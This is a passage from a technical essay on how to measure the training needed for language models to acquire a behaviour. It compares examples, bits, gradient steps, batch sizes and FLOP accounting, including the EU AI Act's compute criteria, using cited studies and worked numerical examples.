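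Then take the final model and measure the average number of bits it needs for answers it has never seen. Multiply this by the number of training examples, n, and subtract it from the first total:

EDL = (bits to encode the n answers while learning) − n × (average bits per held-out answer under the final model)

Suppose the model needs 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits for five successive answers, a total of 11. If the final model still needs 1 bit per held-out answer, we subtract 1 bit for each of the five answers, which leaves an EDL of 6 bits. Those 6 bits measure what the model learned from these examples that also helps it with new ones.

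The subtraction matters because part of every answer may be unpredictable. If the labels are random, a model can memorise the training set but does no better on new questions, and its EDL stays around zero however long it trains. Later passes over the data add nothing to the first total and affect EDL only by changing the final model. EDL therefore doesn't automatically grow with the number of examples seen.

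The number of examples can differ widely from the number of bits they carry. If 1,024 rules are equally plausible and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question, a single example with that answer identifies the rule and carries 10 bits. Donoway and colleagues use a similar case to explain how one example can transform a model's performance. On average, though, a yes-or-no label can't carry more than one bit of information about the rule, because the surprising "yes" is rare and the expected "no" carries very little information. Donoway and colleagues go too far when they suggest that it can.

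At the other extreme, a task may consist of many separate facts, each of which the model has to see at least once. If there are 100 facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. A person who knew which facts mattered could cover them all with 100 examples. Any count of examples for such a task therefore partly measures how well somebody chose them.

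EDL has its own weaknesses as a unit of cost. It depends on the training recipe, since a different learning rate changes how quickly the answers become predictable, so Donoway and colleagues advise holding the recipe fixed in comparisons. It also measures the average improvement in prediction over the test questions, not whether the model meets a criterion for a particular behaviour. A rule that matters in only 1% of the questions adds little to EDL, even if those questions are the dangerous ones.

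### Elicitation and teaching

EDL is most useful for distinguishing elicitation from teaching. *Bits That Count*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, measures EDL across several model families and sizes, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to bring the model to a large fraction of its maximum performance.

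One example may not be enough to reach the criterion, since even a large fraction of maximum performance may fall below it, and the last few points may take many more examples. Even so, if a recipe needs thousands of examples to train an ability the model already has, we should suspect the recipe.

Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment that suggests elicited tasks are not simply easier tasks. Teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication in a different notation, cut the information the target task needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The task was the same, so the reduction came from what the model already knew. Elicitation and teaching also have different learning curves. In elicitation, the EDL per token falls steadily as the training set grows, because the model learns most from the first examples. In teaching, it rises at first, because early examples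 make later ones more useful.

This creates a problem for extrapolation if a behaviour is latent in large models and absent in small ones. This is quite likely, since Huang and colleagues found that only their larger models learned rare tasks from the same pretraining mixture. Measurements on small models would then show how many examples it takes to teach the behaviour, while a forecast for a large model needs the number it takes to elicit it.

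Suppose, with invented numbers, that models with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters lack an ability and each need 5,000 examples to learn it. Models with 30 and 100 billion parameters have it in latent form and each need 50. Neither cost changes with size, but the switch between them can mislead a forecast in either direction:

| Models used for the fit | Fitted exponent for examples | Forecast for 1 trillion parameters | Actual cost in this example |
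|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 3B and 10B | 0 | 5,000 | 50 |
| All five | −1.2 | about 3 | 50 |

The forecast fitted to the small models is a hundred times too high, which is the more worrying error if the behaviour is dangerous. The forecast fitted to all five models extrapolates a one-time drop as if it were a continuing trend. Measuring more models at the same sizes would not fix either forecast, because the relationship does not follow a single power law.

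Real transitions may be more gradual than this. A complicated behaviour draws on many abilities, and a medium-sized model may have only some of them. The cost of training the behaviour would then fall smoothly as models grow, and over a narrow range of sizes the points might lie close to a steep straight line. None of the experiments described here measures one behaviour's cost at every size through such a transition, so it's unclear how sharp the bend usually is. A sensible precaution is to plot EDL per token against training set size for each model, and to fit a line only through models whose curves have the same shape.

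### Episodes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. In policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, the model writes its own attempt at a problem and a checker scores it. The training program then makes the tokens of better attempts more probable and those of worse attempts less probable. One complete attempt is called an episode.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that an episode carries far less information than a supervised example. A supervised answer provides a correction at every token, so its information grows with its length. A policy-gradient episode provides roughly one bit, which records whether the attempt succeeded, even if the episode runs to thousands of tokens. In one of the company's experiments, a model tried about 10,000 problems 32 times each, which supplied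 about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, which makes 5.3 million episodes and about 5.3 million bits.

If each token of a supervised answer carried one bit, about 11,000 examples with 500-token answers would supply as much information as all of R1-Zero's episodes. The number of "examples" in that run could mean either the 5.3 million attempts or the roughly 333,000 times that the program drew a question.

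One bit is also the most that a pass-or-fail result can supply on average. The blog post *bits per sample* notes that the true limit depends on how often the model succeeds, since a result that was nearly certain beforehand tells the model almost nothing. For a one-token answer, its formulas give these values:

| Chance that the model is right | Bits from a pass or fail, at most | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
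|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

At a success rate of 1%, 320,000 episodes would supply at most about 26,000 bits. Reinforcement learning should therefore widen the gap between latent and absent abilities. A model that succeeds one time in ten gets useful feedback from the start, while one that succeeds one time in a million almost never gets any. For a behaviour that small models lack, the number of episodes needed could rise much more steeply as models get smaller than the number of supervised examples needed.

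On longer tasks, a model generates more tokens for each bit of information it receives. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that an attempt could take more than a million output tokens on tasks where a leading model succeeds half the time. At that length, a pass-or-fail score supplies less than one bit per million tokens generated.

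Reinforcement learning often improves a language model a great deal in ten steps, although this argument seems to predict that it should barely work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author calls speculative, suggests that some bits are more useful than others. The single bit from an episode is only about success, whereas most of the information in a supervised answer concerns wording that has little to do with success. According to the post, repeated supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it supplies far more bits per token. The post also cautions that a few bits about success are enough only if the model is already close to the behaviour, and that they could not teach a language from scratch.

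If that explanation is right, we can't convert episodes into supervised examples even by counting both in bits. The conversion rate would depend on how close the model already is to the behaviour, which changes with model size. Someone measuring how much reinforcement learning a model needs to acquire a behaviour would do better to report the number of distinct problems, the attempts per problem and the tokens generated, and to fit those runs separately from the supervised ones.

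## When do examples and gradient steps disagree?

Examples seen and gradient steps can disagree when the batch size changes. A larger batch makes each step more useful but each example less useful, so training can take fewer steps but more examples. At a fixed batch size, the two counts always rise and fall together.

### Why a larger batch helps only up to a point

At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to shift the weights to reduce the loss fastest. The true gradient is an average over all the examples the program might draw, but the program estimates it from only one batch. The estimate differs from the true gradient depending on which examples are in the batch, and this difference is called gradient noise.

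Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the noise by B, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the typical error. Going from 100 examples to 400 therefore reduces the error by the same proportion as going from 1 to 4, but takes 300 extra examples instead of 3. Once the noise is small compared with the gradient, any two random batches give nearly the same direction, so doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic for very little extra progress.

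McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, work out how much progress a step can make. They approximate the loss near the current weights by a quadratic and find the step length that reduces it most on average. The best step is shorter when the direction is noisier, and the expected improvement is

improvement = (largest possible improvement) / (1 + B_noise/B)

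B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights and divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If B_noise is 20, a step makes 20% of the largest possible improvement with a batch of 5, 50% with a batch of 20, and 80% with a batch of 80.

### Trading steps for examples

Adding up these improvements over a whole run gives a relation between the number of steps S and the number of examples processed E when a model reaches a given level of performance:

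(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps needed with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. Since E = B × S, the relation can be rearranged into two simpler formulas:

S = S_min + E_min/B

E = E_min + B × S_min

Suppose that S_min is 100 and E_min is 2,000:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
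| 80 | 125 | 10,000 |

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, which is 20 here. At this batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples. Much smaller batches take many more steps and save few examples, and the reverse is true of much larger batches.

Shuai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size*, show the same disagreement in real runs. They pretrained a model with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, in batches of 1 million to 32 million tokens. Larger batches gave a much lower loss after the same number of steps, but the largest did worse after the same number of tokens, because 100 billion tokens make only about 3,000 batches of 32 million. Batches of 4 million tokens did about as well per token as batches of 1 million, given a suitable learning rate.

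McCandlish and colleagues tested their relation on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, choosing the best constant learning rate for each batch size. The relation fitted most of the results well, although critical batch sizes ranged from about 20 for a small image model to millions for agents playing Dota 2. The critical batch size also typically grew at least tenfold during a run. A stricter criterion therefore tends to have a larger critical batch size, so steps and examples may trade off differently at a criterion of 95% than at 90%.

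The relation is less reliable for very small batches. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that it always implies that a batch of one needs the fewest examples. This conflicts with results for AdamW, a standard method for turning gradients into weight updates, where the best batch size grows with the amount of training data. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies a less common type of language model, finds that each target loss has a minimum batch size as well as a minimum number of steps. The number of examples needed can therefore rise again when batches are too small.

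### A trend that comes from the batch size

Now suppose that models with 1, 8 and 64 billion parameters learn a behaviour equally easily, all with an S_min of 100 and an E_min of 2,000. A researcher trains them with batches of 5, 20 and 80 respectively:

| | 1B | 8B | 64B | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 5 | 20 | 80 | |
| Steps | 500 | 200 | 125 | −0.33 |
| Examples | 2,500 | 4,000 | 10,000 | +0.33 |

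Larger models seem to learn more easily when training is counted in steps and less easily when it is counted in examples, but both trends come entirely from the batch sizes. The exponent for steps is the same as in the earlier worked example, where larger models did need less data, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the step counts alone.

The trend in steps also extrapolates badly. The fitted line predicts about 58 steps for a model with 512 billion parameters, but the model would need at least 100 at any batch size. Converting to FLOPs doesn't remove the error. The 64-billion-parameter model uses 256 times as many FLOPs as the smallest one, but the ratio would have been 64 if both had used the same batch size.

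Researchers may use larger batches for larger models because larger models usually need more processors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that distributed training setups have a minimum batch size for each device. But a larger model also takes up more memory, which can force the batch size down. If the researcher had used batches of 80, 20 and 5 instead, the number of examples would have fallen fourfold with each increase in model size, and larger models would have seemed to learn from less data.

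Gradient accumulation avoids both problems. The training program processes a few examples at a time, adds up their gradients and updates the weights only after a full batch. Every model can then use the same batch size, even when a full batch doesn't fit in memory.

### Is a fixed batch size enough?

A fixed batch size gives the right slope only if the critical batch size is the same for every model. Suppose that E_min falls with model size, from 4,000 to 2,000 to 1,000 examples, and that the researcher uses batches of 20 throughout. If S_min falls in proportion, from 200 to 100 to 50 steps, the critical batch size is always 20. Training then takes 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 examples, which is twice the minimum at each size but has the correct slope. If S_min is instead 100 at every size, the critical batch size falls from 40 to 10. Training then takes 6,000, 4,000 and 3,000 examples, so the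 measured number only halves while E_min falls fourfold.

How the critical batch size changes with scale therefore matters. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (a different group from the Zhang and Liu of the fine-tuning law) pretrained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. They set each model's target loss at the level it reached after training on a fixed number of tokens in batches of 256 sequences, each 512 tokens long. They then counted the steps needed to reach that loss with other batch sizes, tuning the learning rate and other settings.

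A run like this normally lowers its learning rate towards the end, which requires knowing its length in advance, but the experiment is meant to measure that length. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and tested a running average of the weights instead. *Power Lines* (2025) trains for several lengths at each batch size, fits a curve to the final losses and reads off the length that would reach the target loss.

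Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the largest batch size that needs at most 20% more data than the best one. This is stricter than the definition above, which allows twice the minimum. In the worked example, where the minimum is 2,000 examples, the stricter definition gives a critical batch size of 4 instead of 20, so critical batch sizes from different papers are not directly comparable.

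When training data grew in proportion to model size, the fitted critical batch size was 93.2 × N^0.47 sequences, with N in millions of parameters, so it roughly tripled for each tenfold increase in model size. When every model trained on about 3 billion tokens, the fit was 621 × N^0.087, a rise of only 22% per tenfold increase. A 302-million-parameter model also had a larger critical batch size when it trained on more data. The amount of data therefore seems to matter much more than model size.

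Schaipp reaches a similar conclusion from existing pretraining runs. He fits the loss with separate terms for model size, batch size and steps:

L = L₀ + u/N^α + v/M^β + w/S^γ

M is the batch size in tokens, and the other letters are constants. He then sets a target loss and solves for S. The number of steps at each batch size barely changes with N but changes considerably with the amount of data.

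This result compares models at different losses, because Schaipp calculates a separate target for each combination of model size and data, and larger models have to reach a lower one. If the target is the same for all of them, his formula gives fewer steps for larger models. The result is also partly built into the formula, which assumes that N has no effect on the batch and step terms. Schaipp acknowledges that the fit may not capture the effect of model size well, since on one dataset it gives an L₀ of about zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly.

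An acquisition cost normally uses the same criterion for every model, so comparisons at equal loss are more relevant. McCandlish and colleagues found that, at a given loss, the noise scale of an older type of language model hardly depended on the model's size. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for modern language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. If the critical batch size behaves the same way, a fixed batch size gives the right slope. But Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale tends to underestimate the critical batch size of language models, so the noise scale is an imperfect substitute for measuring steps and examples directly.

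### Evidence from fine-tuning

All these results come from pretraining and may not carry over to fine-tuning. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) restates the fit of Zhang and colleagues as a critical batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For a fine-tuning run of 1 million tokens, this gives about 15,000 tokens, or 30 examples of 500 tokens each. This is a rough guess, because the pretraining experiments used more than a thousand times as much data.

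O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) report the closest measurements from fine-tuning in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples, using LoRA with batches of 8 to 64, so runs took from 625 steps down to about 78. Smaller batches reached a lower loss from the same number of examples. If all the batches had been far below the critical size, they should have reached about the same loss. Batch size therefore seems to matter even in the range people commonly use for fine-tuning.

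Other fine-tuning experiments mostly agree. *PLoRA* (2025) reports that changing only the batch size altered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 11.3%, and that small batches worked better. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached about 20% accuracy on mathematics problems with batches of up to 128, but did worse with batches of 256 or more, even with a tuned learning rate. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024), however, reports that large batches may give better final performance but typically need more examples.

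These experiments mostly compare how well a model does after a given amount of training. None measures S_min and E_min for one behaviour across a range of model sizes, so it's unclear whether the critical batch size for a fine-tuned behaviour changes with model size.

A researcher can estimate both numbers with two runs per model. In the worked example, batches of 5 and 80 take 500 and 125 steps. Fitting S = S_min + E_min/B to these results gives an S_min of 100 and an E_min of 2,000. A third batch size would test whether the relation holds for that behaviour. Each batch size needs its own tuned learning rate, since a poor one would distort the estimates.

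### Very short runs

A model can learn some behaviours in only a few dozen gradient steps, especially if the ability is already latent. The number of steps then depends heavily on how the researcher set up the run.

With a large batch, the minimum number of steps can determine the number of examples. Suppose a latent ability has an S_min of 10 steps and an E_min of 20 examples. With batches of 2, the model meets the criterion after 20 steps and 40 examples. With batches of 64, it needs slightly more than 10 steps and about 660 examples, a count that reflects the batch size more than how much data the model needs. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments also hint that the number of sequential steps matters.

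Warm-up can also distort step counts in short runs. Many recipes raise the learning rate gradually over the first steps to keep training stable. If it rises in a straight line over 20 steps, those steps together move the weights about as far as 10 steps at the full rate. If progress depends only on this total, a small model that needs 50 full-rate steps takes about 60 steps, and a large one that needs 5 takes about 14. The tenfold difference between the models shrinks to about fourfold.

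The spacing of tests causes a rounding error. A researcher who tests the model every 100 steps will record a cost of 200 if it first meets the criterion at step 101. Apart from noise in the scores, the error is always upwards and can be nearly as large as the gap between tests. It therefore matters most for the models that learn fastest. In this invented example, each model needs half as many steps as the next smaller one:

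| | Smallest model | | | | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 430 | 215 | 108 | 54 | 27 |
| Recorded, testing every 100 steps | 500 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded, testing at 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

Evenly spaced tests make a 16-fold fall look fivefold. Testing at every doubling overstates the training each model needs by up to a factor of two, but the error is no larger for models that learn quickly, so it doesn't systematically flatten the slope. It does add scatter of about 20% on average, which exceeds the 11% limit Canale calculated for estimating a slope to within 0.1 from five model sizes. Testing at every 20% increase in training would reduce this scatter to about 5%.

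### When steps are the right unit

Steps are a good measure of elapsed time if a researcher can add processors as the batch grows. The processors work on different examples at once, so a step takes about as long with a large batch as with a small one. But steps have to run one after another, and extra processors can't bring the number of steps below S_min. Steps also matter in reinforcement learning when the model has to write new attempts after each update.

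On a single machine, steps can be a poor measure of time. O'Neill and colleagues timed training on one machine with eight processors and found that the time per step grew almost in proportion to the batch size. One pass over the data took the same time, to within roughly 10%, with batches of 8 as with batches of 64. In the worked example, training with batches of 80 would take a quarter as long as with batches of 5 if every step took the same time, but four times as long if time were proportional to the number of examples.

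Steps are also a poor guide to how much data someone must collect. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports a pretraining run that increased its batch size along the way, took 43% fewer steps than a run with small batches throughout, and reached a slightly lower final loss. The saving came from the larger batches, so it is not evidence that the model needed less data.

Even a step count with a stated batch size can be ambiguous. Some training programs pack several short examples into one sequence, so a batch of 256 sequences may contain many more than 256 examples.

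## What goes into FLOPs and fractions of pretraining compute?

A FLOP count depends only on the arithmetic the training program carries out, not on how it groups examples into batches or packs them into sequences. Whoever does the count still has to decide which arithmetic to include. The usual estimate, 6ND, suits full fine-tuning of an ordinary model on short texts that already exist. In other cases it can be wrong by a third or by a factor of ten, and if the error varies with model size, it also changes the slope of the trend.

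### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying weight matrices by the lists of numbers that represent tokens. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, multiplies every weight by one number and adds the result to a running total. That makes 2 FLOPs per weight, or 2N per token for a model with N weights.

In the backward pass, the program works back from the prediction error to find how to change the weights. At every matrix, it computes how the error would change if the matrix's input changed, which it uses to do the same calculations for the layer below. It also computes how the error would change if the weights changed, which determines the update. Each computation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes 4N FLOPs per token. Adding the forward pass's 2N gives a total of 6N.

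Many programs save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass, which can add another 2N FLOPs per token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has duties under the EU's AI Act. They approximate the training compute of large language models as 6ND and let developers leave out recomputation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, consider this exclusion a loophole.

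The Commission also accepts hardware-based estimates, which multiply the number of processors by the running time, the peak speed of each processor and the average fraction of that speed used. These estimates usually include recomputation, because it takes up processor time, so two careful estimates of the same run can differ by a third.

### Why LoRA saves only a third

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning but saves much less arithmetic. The program still runs the forward pass through each frozen matrix, and it still passes the error back through that matrix to reach the trainable weights in lower layers. It skips only the calculation of how to change the frozen weights. For an n-by-n matrix with LoRA of rank r, the multiply-adds per token (2 FLOPs each) are:

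| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, frozen matrix | LoRA, two added matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | n² | n² | 2nr |
| Passing the error to the layer below | n² | n² | 2nr |
| Working out the weight changes | n² | 0 | 2nr |
| Total | 3n² | 2n² | 6nr |

Dividing LoRA's total by that of full fine-tuning gives

(2n² + 6nr) / 3n² = 2/3 + 2r/n

With n = 4,096 and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 0.8% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but takes 67% as much arithmetic. At rank 256 it takes 79%, and at a rank of about 683, one sixth of n, it saves no arithmetic. The saving is larger if only the upper layers have LoRA matrices, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest of those layers.

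This saving can create a false trend. Suppose that models with 1, 8 and 64 billion parameters need 8 million, 1 million and 125,000 tokens respectively to learn a behaviour. Under full fine-tuning, each model takes 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so the scaling exponent is 0. But the researcher doesn't have enough memory to fully fine-tune the largest model, so she trains it with LoRA. If it needs the same number of tokens, it takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and the fitted exponent becomes −0.1 only because the method changed. For someone who would use LoRA anyway, the saving is real, but it doesn't keep increasing as models grow.

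Applying 6ND to every run hides the drop but overstates LoRA's FLOPs by about half. It is cleaner to use one method at every size, or to run both on at least one model and measure the difference.

### Long documents and mixture-of-experts models

The estimate 6ND counts only multiplications by weights. In attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier text, the model also compares each token with the tokens before it, and this arithmetic involves no weights. The longer the text, the more comparisons each token needs. For a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the extra arithmetic is roughly the length of the text divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token). As a share of 6ND, it comes to:

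| Tokens in the text | Width 2,048 | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 203% | 102% | 51% |

These widths are typical of models with about 1, 8 and 64 billion parameters. On texts of 50,000 tokens, 6ND leaves out two thirds of the smallest model's arithmetic and one third of the largest model's. Including attention lowers the exponent for FLOPs by about 0.17, so converting from tokens to FLOPs adds about 0.83 to the exponent instead of 1. LoRA also reduces compute less on long texts, because attention has no weights to freeze. At 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the reduction is about a sixth.

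A footnote in the Commission's guidelines would not prevent this error. It treats attention as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, so a model with only a million parameters would pass the test on a text of a million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, use a much stricter test, comparing the model's width with one twelfth of the context length.

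For mixture-of-experts models, N should count only the parameters used for each token. These models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion for any one token, training takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, and using the total would overstate this tenfold. The fraction of pretraining compute is the same with either count, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one.

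The choice of parameter count still matters for the horizontal axis of the plot. In the earlier worked example, the number of examples halved with each eightfold increase in size. With that slope, a line fitted to ordinary models would give forecasts for this mixture-of-experts model that differ by a factor of about 2.2, depending on whether its size is counted as 10 billion or 100 billion parameters. It isn't obvious which count better predicts how readily such a model learns.

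### Text that a model has to write first

In reinforcement learning, a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs to generate a token and 6N to train on it, so the total is 8N per token if the program trains once on everything it samples. The total per trained token is higher if the program discards some attempts. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and the program trains on four of them, the compute per token of attempt length is 16 × 2N + 4 × 6N = 56N FLOPs. Counting only the training would give 24N. Small models that rarely succeed may have to sample more attempts for each useful one, so leaving out sampling can understate their compute the most.

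Supervised examples can have the same hidden cost if another model writes them. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 1 million tokens of training text, which takes 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Three smaller models each learn a behaviour from this text:

| Model trained | FLOPs for training | FLOPs including writing the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8B | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ |
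| 64B | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Training compute rises 64-fold with model size, but total compute rises only by about half, because generating the text takes the same compute whichever model is trained on it. Including generation therefore lowers the exponent relating compute to model size from 1 to about 0.09. If people had written the same million tokens, the writing would have added no FLOPs, though Casper and colleagues point out that human-written data is expensive.

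The Commission counts the computation used to generate training data for some models but not others. For models trained with enough computation to raise the question of "systemic risk", developers should count the computation used to generate text, including text they discard, unless the text is public. If they generate 100 non-public samples and keep 10, all 100 count. For other general-purpose models, developers should count only computation that directly contributes to changing the weights.

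Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends but exclude resources that others have released for free. Under either approach, the million tokens above could account for most of the cost or none of it, depending on whether the text was already available to download.

A researcher must also decide whether to count failed runs. The Commission lets developers leave out exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data, while Casper and colleagues want discarded branches of development included, such as when a developer trains several models and keeps the best. An acquisition cost covers only the successful run, which is the right figure for someone who already has the recipe. Finding the recipe might take fifty runs instead of one, so a researcher would do well to report the total compute including the search as well.

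### What is the fraction a fraction of?

Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. That is 10⁻⁶ of its pretraining compute if it was pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, and 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ if it was pretrained on 15 trillion, as Meta's Llama-3-8B was.

Differences of this size are common among small models. The Commission lists several real ones, without naming them, to show how it estimates training compute. The last column below adds a hypothetical behaviour that every model learns from the same 1 million tokens:

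| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOPs | Fraction for 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.5B | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.7B | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2.5B | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2.6B | 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3.8B | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

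The smallest model had more pretraining compute than the largest. A line fitted to the fractions has an exponent of about +1.2, so larger models seem to need a rapidly growing share of their pretraining compute, even though all six learn the behaviour from the same amount of text. The exponent would have been 0 if all the models had been pretrained on equal amounts of text.

"Pretraining tokens" can also be ambiguous when a dataset is repeated. The developer of the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained it for 164 passes through a 61-billion-token dataset, for a total of 10 trillion tokens seen. FLOPs depend on tokens seen, so using the dataset size as D_pre would make the fraction 164 times too large.

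### Small models made from large ones

Developers often make a small model from a larger one. In distillation, the small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In pruning, the developer removes some of a large model's weights and trains the rest further, often with distillation as well.

Suppose a developer prunes an 8-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, down to 4 billion parameters and then distils the original into it using 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the smaller model on 1 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The fraction depends on how much of the smaller model's history counts:

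| What counts as pretraining | FLOPs | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's own training | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| That, and running the teacher on the same text | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both, and the teacher's own pretraining | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The highest fraction is about 300 times the lowest. If a family's small models were pruned from larger ones and its large models were pretrained in the ordinary way, counting only each model's own training will make the fraction fall steeply with size for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

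Published proposals differ on what to count. For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute used to train any weights the new model starts from, but not the compute used to train a distillation teacher. The total for a pruned model would therefore include its parent's training compute, while the total for a model that starts from random weights and learns by distillation would exclude its teacher's.

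Casper and colleagues would count the teacher in both cases, unless the developer got it for free from someone else. They call DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of under $6 million misleadingly low because it leaves out the more powerful teacher. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model in this way.

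Counting the teacher's compute makes some sense if the goal is to predict how easily a small model will learn something, since the small model's abilities partly come from the teacher. But none of these conventions is based on evidence about fine-tuning, and measuring cost by the number of tokens needed avoids having to choose between them.

The pretraining total often isn't public. The Commission asks developers to estimate their own training compute to within 30%, but an outsider may have to guess from model size and release date. With five model sizes spread evenly over a hundredfold range, a threefold error in the largest model's total changes the exponent for the fraction by about 0.19. Converting a predicted fraction for a closed model into FLOPs also requires knowing its pretraining compute.

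### Longer pretraining can also change the cost itself

The length of pretraining affects the denominator, but it can also change how a model responds to fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs. The model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions.

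Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to growing sensitivity. When they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time, the same amount of random noise added to the weights did more damage to those pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower learning rate can limit the damage, but it may prevent the model from learning the new task well. With the learning rate tuned, long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself in two of six datasets.

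They measured how good the models were after fine-tuning, not how much fine-tuning they needed to reach a fixed score. If a criterion is close to the best score a model can reach, slightly lowering that best score could greatly increase the amount of fine-tuning needed or put the criterion out of reach. An easy criterion might be unaffected. The amount needed could even fall. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) concludes that overtrained models are more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. Such a model might pass a narrow test sooner but fail a requirement to keep its general abilities. In Marosi and Antal's experiment with capital cities, the later checkpoints of a pretraining run also needed fewer tokens than the earlier ones.

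Overtraining could also affect the trend across model sizes. Developers often pretrain every model in a family on the same amount of text, so the smallest models get the most tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues found no catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, an amount that harmed the 1-billion-parameter model. If overtraining makes a behaviour harder for small models to acquire, the training it needs will seem to fall with model size faster than it would if each model's pretraining were proportional to its size. The evidence for this bias is limited, but neither dividing by D_pre nor counting tokens would remove it.

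### One third of the original compute in EU law

The fraction of pretraining compute has a legal role in the EU. Under the AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

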